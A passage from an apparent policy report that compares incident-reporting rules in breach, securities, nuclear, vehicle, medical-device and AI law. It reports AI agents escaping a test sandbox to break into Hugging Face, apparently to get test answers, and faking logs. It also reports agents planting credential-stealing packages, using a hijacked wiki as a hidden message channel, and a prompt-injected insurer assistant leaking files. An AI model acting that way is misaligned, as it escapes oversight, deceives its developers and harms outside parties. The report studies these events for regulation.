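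Leaving HIPAA aside, suppose all 2,000 of the insurer's customers live in Florida. The insurer might claim the state law's exception for good-faith access by an "employee or agent", but that would be a stretch, since the assistant was collecting files for a stranger. If the access was unauthorized, the insurer must report it to the state's Department of Legal Affairs within 30 days, as Florida requires for breaches affecting at least 500 people. A finding that the breach was harmless can excuse the insurer from writing to customers, but not from making that report. Florida thus has a listed-event rule for telling the state about larger breaches and a presumption rule for telling the people affected, which addresses much of the concern about useless letters while still informing the regulator.

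### Materiality for investors

US public companies follow a harm-first rule when they disclose cyber incidents to investors, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to disclose only incidents they determine to be material. Under a test the Supreme Court set in 1976, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. A company has four business days to disclose an incident after determining that it is material, not after discovering it, but it may not unreasonably delay that determination. It must disclose the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business, as Merken and Scarcella explain.

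The case for requiring signs of harm first is stronger for disclosure to investors than for disclosure to customers. A false alarm can lower the share price and lose money for the investors whom disclosure is supposed to protect. A likely effect on the company's finances may be enough to require disclosure, even without proof of a loss. But a company does not have to disclose an unresolved incident that would not matter to investors however it turned out.

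Judging incidents one at a time can hide a pattern. Taft notes that the SEC originally proposed requiring disclosure when a series of individually immaterial incidents became material together. The final rule is narrower and treats a series of *related* unauthorized occurrences as one incident. If attackers used a hundred unrelated emails to trick a company's AI assistant into opening a few files each time, the company might never have to disclose the incidents, even though together they would reveal a serious weakness.

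Some trade associations think even this rule requires disclosure too soon. According to LexBlog, they say it leads to premature disclosures, which are less useful to investors and give rise to class actions based on incomplete information. They want the SEC to rescind the rule and rely on its general disclosure rules. If the SEC refuses, they want it to use a definition of an incident closer to the banking regulators'. That definition requires *actual* harm to a system or its information, so adopting it would exclude many unresolved incidents. The associations represent companies that would have to disclose less. The four-day deadline also doesn't start running until the company has decided that the incident is material, which weakens their complaint about timing.

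### When the company judges its own case

The main objection to a harm-first rule is that the company judges its own case. Presumption rules have the same problem, but it is worse under a harm-first rule because a company can comply by finding no signs of harm. Supporters can respond by proposing duties to investigate and keep records, outside review, and penalties.

Under Australia's Privacy Act, a company that fails to assess a suspected breach reasonably and promptly violates the Act, even if the breach turns out to be harmless. But this duty applies only once the company has reason to suspect a breach. In a survey by the security company Delinea, cited by Information Age, only 12% of Australian firms could detect, as it happened, AI tools or agents reaching sensitive data beyond their intended scope. Delinea sells security products and has an interest in alarming results, but if the figure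 is even roughly right, many companies will miss the early signs on which a harm-first rule depends.

Written findings make a weak decision easier to challenge. Florida requires a company that decides not to notify individuals to put its finding in writing and keep it for at least five years. A company can still write a confident memo based on little evidence, but the memo's author knows that a regulator or a customer's lawyer may later compare it with the logs.

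Outside review is a better safeguard, and Florida requires some. The company must consult the relevant law enforcement agencies before it decides, and must send its written finding to the Department of Legal Affairs within 30 days. Companies would not otherwise have to report a breach affecting fewer than 500 people to the state. Officials learn of such a breach from the finding, and can then ask for the forensic report and question the company's reasoning. HIPAA does not require a company to send its risk assessment to HHS, so in this respect Florida's law is stricter than the federal presumption, even though it uses an apparent harm test.

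In Australia, the Commissioner can review a company's decision not to notify after the company has made it. The Commissioner can demand documents about a suspected breach from the company or anyone else who has them. If the Commissioner disagrees with the decision, the usual first step is to ask the company to reconsider. If they still disagree, the company can make a formal submission, after which the Commissioner can order it to notify. This gives the company a fair hearing before it has to announce anything, which addresses the worry about unfounded accusations. But the Commissioner has to hear about the breach first, perhaps from a customer's complaint or a hacker's post, and by then the warning may be too late to help.

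Penalties are meant to make a dishonest finding not worth the risk. Florida can fine a company $1,000 a day for the first 30 days of a failure to notify and $50,000 for each further 30-day period, which comes to $280,000 after 180 days. If the failure lasts longer, the maximum total fine is $500,000. That limit applies per breach, however many people are affected, so for a breach involving two million people it is 25 cents per person. A company that saw a one-in-twenty chance of getting caught would face an expected fine of at most $25,000, which could easily be less than the cost of sending notification letters.

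Larger fines would help, but they should depend on whether the company's finding was reasonable at the time. If a company also had to pay for honest mistakes, it would have good reason to report whenever it was in doubt, and the harm-first rule would start to work like a presumption.

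## The case for reporting listed events whether or not they did harm

Supporters of listed-event rules argue that harm is a poor guide to what a regulator needs to know, because luck often decides whether a failure hurts anyone. Suppose several insurers use the same assistant and attackers send each of them the same email. As before, each attack has a 30% chance of getting files out. If insurers report only confirmed leaks, the regulator learns of the weakness only after an average of about 3.3 attacks (1/0.3), even if every leak is discovered immediately. The chance that the first three attacks produce no report is about 34% (0.7³). If insurers must report whenever the assistant obeys such an email, the regulator learns of the first attack and can warn the others. This argument supports reports to a regulator much more than letters to customers, who cannot repair the assistant.

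An event is also easier to verify than its effects. A regulator can use the logs to check the insurer's account of what the assistant did, but it would have much more trouble checking the investigators' estimate of 30%.

### Nuclear plants report first and retract later

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rewrote its reporting rules in 1983, partly in response to the accident at Three Mile Island. Plant operators must now notify the NRC within hours of certain events. The table lists the main triggers from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, where "technical specifications" are the operating limits in a plant's license.

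| Deadline | Events an operator must report |
|---|---|
| One hour | Declaring an emergency; departing from the technical specifications under a clause that allows this in an emergency |
| Four hours | Starting a shutdown that the technical specifications require; an unplanned activation of the reactor protection system while the reactor is critical; a discharge of emergency cooling water into the reactor system that happened or should have happened; a health, safety or environmental event that the operator plans to announce or report to another agency |
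| Eight hours | Serious degradation of the plant or its main safety barriers; an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly degrades safety; unplanned activation of other listed safety systems; anything that "could have prevented" a system from performing a safety function, such as shutting down the reactor; taking a radioactively contaminated person to an outside medical facility; a major loss of emergency communications |

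A nuclear plant operator may have to report an event even if nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped. Some reporting triggers are plain facts, such as whether a shutdown has begun. Others call for judgment. NRC's *Event Report Guidelines*, a 2013 manual, discusses the phrase "could have prevented" in a parallel rule that requires written reports within 60 days. NRC staff take the phrase to mean a reasonable expectation that the equipment would have failed to do its job, whether or not it was needed at the time. In one example, a plant finds a crack three-quarters of the way through a valve stem. The valve has not failed, but engineers conclude that further cracking could have disabled it, and a valve in a different system contains the same unsuitable material. The plant's duty to report under that rule depends on whether its engineers would have expected both valves to fail.

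An operator that reports an event and later decides it was not reportable can call the NRC again to retract the notice. The NRC sets no time limit for this, but expects "sound, logical bases" for the withdrawal. It keeps the original notice in its database, along with the retraction. (It deletes written reports that an operator cancels.)

On April 20, 2018, the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee notified the NRC of an unanalyzed condition about five hours after the event. NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 06, 2018* (2018) marks the notice as retracted and last updated on June 5, so the regulator had known about the condition for more than six weeks by then. Retracted notices stay on file, so researchers could also count them and see whether some plants withdraw unusually many.

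This procedure changes when a company has to prove its case. Under HIPAA, a company that finds a low probability of compromise keeps its assessment on file, and HHS may never learn of the incident. Here, an operator that wants to retract a notice must make its case to a regulator that already knows about the event and can ask questions while the evidence is fresh. If the investigation is inconclusive, the operator has no good ground for a retraction and the report stands.

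However, proving that an event was harmless does not always allow an operator to retract its report. An operator cannot withdraw a report of a required shutdown by showing that the shutdown went smoothly, since the shutdown itself was on the list. It can withdraw a report of a condition that "significantly degrades" safety by showing that the condition did not significantly degrade it. Legislators writing an AI rule would have to choose between these two approaches. Suppose the insurer reported within hours of finding the email and later found a record of a filter blocking every outgoing message. It could retract the report if the list covered suspected disclosures of customer data, but not if the list covered any prompt injection that the assistant obeyed.

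In 2018 the nuclear industry's trade association petitioned the NRC to abolish all immediate reports of nonemergency events. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2020) called these reports outdated and a burden without any benefit to public health and safety. Its members would have less work if the reports ended, but the regulator has partly agreed with them. NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) had already cut reports of events with "little or no safety significance". In response to the petition, NRC staff proposed dropping more, including reports that require no prompt action from the agency. Neither change would make proof of harm a condition of reporting, because the dispute is about which harmless events plants should have to phone in within hours.

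### Crashes, whoever was at fault

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required reports of crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Its order currently applies to 106 named manufacturers and operators. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive.

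NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, sets the current triggers. A company must report a crash on a public road within five days of receiving notice of it if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash

- killed someone or sent someone to a hospital for treatment,
- set off an air bag,
- involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or
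- led to a vehicle being towed away, if an automated driving system was involved.

Automated driving systems also have a monthly report for less serious crashes. It covers crashes with expected property damage above $1,000, and crashes with less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

The duty to report under the order does not depend on cause or fault, but a crash must still cause some damage or injury, or allegedly do so. If a speeding driver hits an automated car and an air bag goes off in either vehicle, the company must report the crash. The 30-second window covers the handover between the system and the driver, and it also prevents a company from avoiding a report because its system gave up control just before the impact.

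Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a report is due whether or not the company has verified the information or agrees with it, and a customer complaint, news story or lawsuit can count as notice. Some commenters wanted independent verification, but NHTSA rejected the idea in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) because it would delay reports that the agency wants while the evidence is fresh. Companies correct the record afterwards, and NHTSA expects them to update about 9% of five-day reports on Level 2 systems and 4% of those on automated driving systems. These low figures do not prove that the first reports are accurate, since the order does not require companies to look for more details.

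Minor crashes can reveal a serious defect. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes in Texas in which, among other failures, cars changed lanes into the path of other vehicles. The only injury it mentions was minor. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026, and in August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software might change lanes or merge without yielding. A rule that required reports only of serious injuries would probably have excluded all 16 crashes. NHTSA may not have relied only on its crash-reporting order, since it also reads consumer complaints and media reports.

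The order works less well when a company does not know about a crash. Many Level 2 cars record little data and send little to the manufacturer, which may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. So NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better telemetry may report more crashes because it learns of more. A listed-event rule has the same problem as harm-first rules, so it needs a separate duty to keep records.

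### Medical devices and doubtful cases

Any list will produce borderline cases. Under Article 87 of the EU's medical device law, Regulation 2017/745, a manufacturer that is uncertain whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway. The law requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, defined as those that led, might have led or might lead to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. They normally have 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases, and the same deadlines apply when they are uncertain. They can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

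Part 803 of the US Food and Drug Administration's regulations covers near misses by requiring medical device manufacturers to report any malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report.

Suppose an infusion pump stops delivering a drug, an alarm sounds, and a nurse replaces the pump before the patient is harmed. Under US rules, the manufacturer has to consider what could happen if the pump failed the same way again and a nurse arrived too late. Under the EU rule, it has to consider whether this failure might have led to serious harm, and it must report the failure if it can't decide. Both rules require a judgment about possible harm, so neither is a pure listed-event rule, but under either one the manufacturer can't skip a report just because the patient was unharmed.

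Under the EU default, the insurer would have to report even if the list covered only disclosures of customer data, because the default in effect adds a presumption to the list.

### Proposals for AI

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) puts frontier AI development in the same "security-critical" category as civilian nuclear power and aviation, and calls for mandatory incident reporting after a system is deployed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, goes further, recommending mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara wrote it after several incidents, including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

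A model that breaks out of a test environment may harm nobody, and there may be no customers to notify. The breakout still shows that the developer's controls failed, perhaps before the developer has sold the model to anyone. A rule that required reports only after harm would miss some of the least damaging opportunities to learn from such failures.

GovAI also wants legislators to specify what data developers must preserve, which would address NHTSA's problem with poor telemetry. It calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and for regulators to check that developers fix the failures they find. A report does little for safety if nobody works out why the event happened.

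GovAI suggests piloting safe harbors, which limit the legal consequences of reporting, to encourage early and candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that developers are reluctant to disclose information that could increase their legal risk, and proposes protecting them from liability arising from their participation. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit, refunded in stages if they take part in good faith.

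Wei and Heim observe that learning from incidents and holding companies responsible often require opposite designs, and that few systems try to do both. A broad safe harbor could let a company escape responsibility for reckless conduct by reporting it. A narrower one could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but leave them free to prove the failure in other ways. The narrower protection would probably be enough for a near miss, where there may be no injured person to bring a lawsuit.

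In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) propose combining mandatory reports by companies with voluntary reports and a channel for the public, journalists and watchdog groups. Each source has gaps. Voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare, while public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on media coverage. A legal mandate covers only the companies and events it names, so voluntary reports could catch what it leaves out. Outside reports would also help a regulator discover that a company had not reported an incident.

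The CSET proposal does not by itself remove harm from the reporting trigger, because Dixon and Frase describe an AI incident as an event in which someone or something suffered harm, and they leave which incidents to report for later work. Their hybrid could work with any of the three rules, but it suits a listed-event rule especially well because outsiders can help identify events missing from the list.

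### Where lists fail

A list can include only events that its drafters thought of. One written for chatbots that give dangerous advice might omit an agent that attacks another company's computers. Even in nuclear power, where the technology changes slowly, the wording needs regular attention. *Event Report Guidelines* (LaFlamme, 2024), a supplement to the NRC's manual, clarified the trigger for degraded and unanalyzed conditions, which Watts Bar had used in 2018. NHTSA has amended its order three times since 2021. An AI regulator would need similar freedom to revise its list, and a general clause for serious events that nobody foresaw. The NRC has such a clause for information with significant implications for public safety, but relying on one brings back the discretion that a list is supposed to remove.

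Companies can also put an event in the wrong category. Under earlier versions of NHTSA's order, some companies classified automated driving systems as Level 2 and vice versa. NHTSA does not call this deliberate, but the mistake matters because automated driving systems have stricter reporting rules. The insurer could log the hidden instruction as an ordinary phishing email, and so avoid a duty to report prompt injections. A duty based on what the assistant did, such as opening files that its user had not asked for, would be harder to evade than one based on the type of attack. At least under the NRC's general clause, a plant "cannot evade the rule by never 'finding' information to be significant", because its efforts to evaluate the information can show that it took the matter seriously.

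Near misses are the hardest events to list, because almost any event could have caused harm if enough safeguards had failed. Wei and Heim separate a hazard, which is a dangerous condition in a system, from a near miss, which is an event. An assistant that cannot reliably tell its user's instructions apart from the text of an email is a constant hazard. It is less clear whether each malicious email is a near miss if the assistant ignores it, or if the assistant obeys it and a filter blocks the result.

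The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014* uses a numerical definition, counting events that raised the risk of damage to a reactor core at least tenfold, of which there were nine in 2014. This works because nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of core damage, whereas AI companies have no agreed estimate of the chance that an assistant will leak customer files. NHTSA has avoided the problem by declining to require reports of near misses without an impact, saying they would increase the burden on companies.

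Another possible limit comes from the NRC's list. Under the "could have prevented" trigger, an operator need not report the failure of a single component if backup equipment in the same system was available and able to do the job. A similar exception for AI would exempt from reporting most malicious emails that a working safeguard stops. But it could also excuse an insurer whose assistant obeyed the email and whose filter then caught the files. Another insurer with the same assistant but no filter would then get no warning.

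## What AI incident laws require today

Most AI incident laws base reporting duties mainly on harm. In California, three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition in laws due to take effect at the start of 2027. The EU's AI Act also bases reporting on harm, although the European Commission reads its rules for the most capable models as covering serious cybersecurity breaches too. That difference mattered in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI notified EU regulators, while a California official said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold.

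### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The table lists the elements of SB 53's four kinds of incident.

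| Kind of incident | Event | Harm | Cause | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or someone altering or copying them | Death or bodily injury | The harm results from the access, alteration or copying | Any bodily injury is enough |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" materializes | Death, serious injury or property damage | The developer's work on the model, or its use, contributes materially | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
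| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | The loss of control causes the harm | Any bodily injury is enough |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None needed | None needed | The behavior "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a developer's best model, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to a death or an injury. By then the developer might be unable to trace the harm to the theft, because the thief could have run the model anywhere.

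The catastrophe category covers only a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. If an escaped agent attacked several banks and cost them $900 million, but physically injured nobody, the loss would fall below the catastrophe threshold. The incident would not be a reportable loss of control either, because that requires a physical injury.

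Only the deception category requires no harm, but the developer has to decide whether the model's behavior shows a materially greater risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, from the legal research institute LawAI, argues that no developer can make that judgment with confidence.

SB 53 presumes none of these elements. Only the Attorney General can sue over a missing report, and would ordinarily have to prove that the incident met the definition. The Act does shift the burden of proof to the developer in whistleblower cases, though not in cases over unreported incidents. Once an employee shows that retaliation for a protected disclosure probably contributed to, say, a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway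 for independent reasons.

The deadline also favors a developer that does not know what happened. The 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and three of the four categories of incident include harm in their definition. A developer that knows its model escaped, but not whether it injured anyone, can say it has not yet discovered such an incident. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish and follow a procedure for identifying these incidents, but the Act does not set a standard for how hard they must look. Unlike HIPAA, the Act also does not require a developer that decides against reporting to record its reasons.

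The report can be short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to. The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large developers.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the state's online portal, where members of the public can also report incidents. Large developers must separately send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could alert officials to a danger before anyone is hurt, but only if the developer has chosen to assess it.

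The health insurer with the hijacked assistant would not have to report the incident to California under SB 53, because it did not train a frontier model. The company that trained the assistant's model probably would not have to report it either, because the theft of medical files is not a bodily injury. Nearly all reporting requirements for incidents like this one still come from data breach laws.

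### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendments narrowed the reporting duty. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original version could require developers to report an event that suggested a model could cause "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, even if no such harm had occurred. Such events included a model acting without a user's request, unauthorized access to its weights, and a critical failure of the developer's controls.

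Arnold and Llerena (2026) found in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. A developer in any of the three states therefore has to report an incident only if it finds a death, an injury, a catastrophe, or deception that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

New York differs on how sure the developer has to be before reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a developer must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has.

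Suppose attackers steal a model's weights, and a few weeks later an AI system disables a hospital's equipment and a patient dies. The developer suspects that the attackers used its model, but they may have used a similar one. In California, the developer could argue that it is still investigating and has discovered nothing reportable. In New York, it has 72 hours to report once the evidence supports a reasonable belief that a reportable incident occurred. This standard is lower than California's, but it applies to the same demanding list of elements. A developer that saw a 30% chance that its model had injured someone could probably still say that it did not reasonably believe the model had done so.

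New York's report is as brief as California's. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the same four items.

### Two reporting duties in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
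- an infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 uses this definition for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 uses it for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones.

Article 73 requires providers to report only harm that has occurred, but they must report it even without proof that their system caused it. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a "reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

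For example, an AI system that ranks emergency calls might give a man's heart attack a low priority, and he might die before the ambulance arrives. The provider must report the death if the ranking is reasonably likely to have contributed, even though nobody may ever know whether a faster ambulance would have saved him. If a dispatcher notices the mistake and sends an ambulance in time, Article 73 requires no report. The EU's medical device law also covers incidents that might have led to serious harm. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained similar wording, but the final law left it out.

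The health insurer's assistant probably falls outside Article 73 as well. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance, but not reading staff email or opening files.

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal did not change Article 73's date, but the article applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so delaying the classification rules would in practice postpone the reports too.

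The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. Because the duty applies only after harm has occurred, a report can only help prevent later incidents.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The article does not have its own definition of a serious incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, on the legal site Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) explain that legislators wrote the definition in Article 3(49) for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models. They note that "property"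 here appears to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition would leave out many cyberattacks, however much data the attacker took.

The Commission has tried to fill this gap. Its guidelines interpret serious incidents to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show compliance, requires a report if a model's involvement directly or indirectly led to such a breach. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

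For cybersecurity, the code comes close to a listed-event rule. Before it has to report, a developer must find that a serious breach occurred and that its model was involved, but not that anyone suffered a further loss. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds the courts, and a developer that has not signed the code could rely on the Act's narrower wording.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a public platform where people share AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on two of its models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released on July 9 while the incident was under way. The other was a more powerful internal model that it did not plan to release. For the test, OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards and confined the agents to an environment without internet access.

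The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 of them took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without outside help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports both companies' accounts of the damage. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, applications or packages. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, product functionality or service availability, presumably referring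 to its own customers, products and services.

If the five datasets contained personal information, any duty under data breach law to notify people would normally fall on Hugging Face or its customers, who held the data. OpenAI had the best evidence of what its agents had done, but only an AI law could require it to report as the developer of the attacking agents.

In late August, OpenAI published a fuller report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent one. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded. A regulator would want to know both, but SB 53 would not have required even a mandatory report to cover them.

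Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, and none of the incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Why California's threshold was not met

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The agency later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

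The first three categories are easy to rule out. No one reported a death or an injury, and nothing suggests a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but under SB 53 that counts only if someone is hurt.

The incident comes closer to meeting the definition of the deception category. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it might meet some parts of that definition but doubted that it met them all. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation made deception easier to establish, since it found that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

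The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably does not exempt OpenAI either. The test was meant to measure hacking skills on a contained task, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that OpenAI had designed it to produce an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena considered the remaining requirement, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The incident did limited financial damage and injured nobody, far short of mass casualties. But the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents had done both. A reasonable official could have decided either way, which is a serious weakness in a trigger that developers have to apply to themselves within 15 days.

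Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires developers to determine whether an incident shows greater danger before they report it. Developers often can't tell until someone has investigated, and one purpose of a report is to start that investigation. A law with this requirement will miss the incidents officials most need to understand.

SB 53 also may not have covered the main model involved. The law requires reports only for incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and LawAI notes that public data does not show whether the internal model passed that threshold. OpenAI has since called for a stronger law, and the governor has ordered officials to recommend a new definition.

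### Why OpenAI notified the EU

The most likely basis for the notification is the provision on cybersecurity breaches in the code of practice, which OpenAI signed. Bastians and Herbosch doubt that the wording of Article 3(49) alone required a notification. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, no public evidence pointed to a sufficiently serious violation of fundamental rights, and the agents damaged no physical property.

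The code and guidelines support reading a breach "related to the model" to include attacks by the model as well as attacks on it. The guidelines give the example of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that the number of agents, the controls they bypassed and the transcripts they falsified help to show that this breach was serious.

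The Act applies mainly to models on the EU market. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and lawmakers disagree about how these rules apply when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.

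Bastians and Herbosch think GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement was a more natural trigger for a report than the internal model's, but the report had to cover both to be informative. If only the internal model had escaped, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting it. They therefore think the notification was partly luck, and warn that similar incidents may go unreported.

OpenAI's handling of other incidents supports that concern. According to Bastians and Herbosch, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages in May 2026, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious allegations. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).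 OpenAI has also not said whether it notified the AI Office of a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI notified the AI Office of a third case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages for two months. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived. The date matters because the law requires a report without undue delay, and the incident took place in the spring.

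The wiki case is also legally difficult because nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Next Web points out that the code sets no obvious reporting deadline when a model behaves in unintended ways without a concrete consequence. A presumption of harm might bring such a case within the law, but it would not have helped anyone detect it. Outside researchers found both the wiki and the activity on RubyGems.

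### The EU inquiries and California's lawsuit

News reports disagree about whether the EU has opened an investigation. In October 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Punto Informatico ran the headline *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* ("European Commission opens investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI").

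The Commission describes its action more narrowly. A spokesperson said in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of December 6, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, but Bloomberg's sources expected it to open them in December or January.

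The requests were for more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organizations based in the EU. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. That would be a different violation from failing to report, so OpenAI's notification would not protect the company. Developers may notice that OpenAI's report helped draw regulators' attention, which is one reason some researchers favor safe harbors.

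On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that interferes with rights the community shares. Neither claim depends on whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident.

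Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

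According to the complaint, as Xinhua describes it, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Even if the figures are correct, they do not show that OpenAI broke a reporting law. SB 53's loss-of-control category does not require a developer to report such incidents if nobody was hurt.

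## What HIPAA breach statistics show

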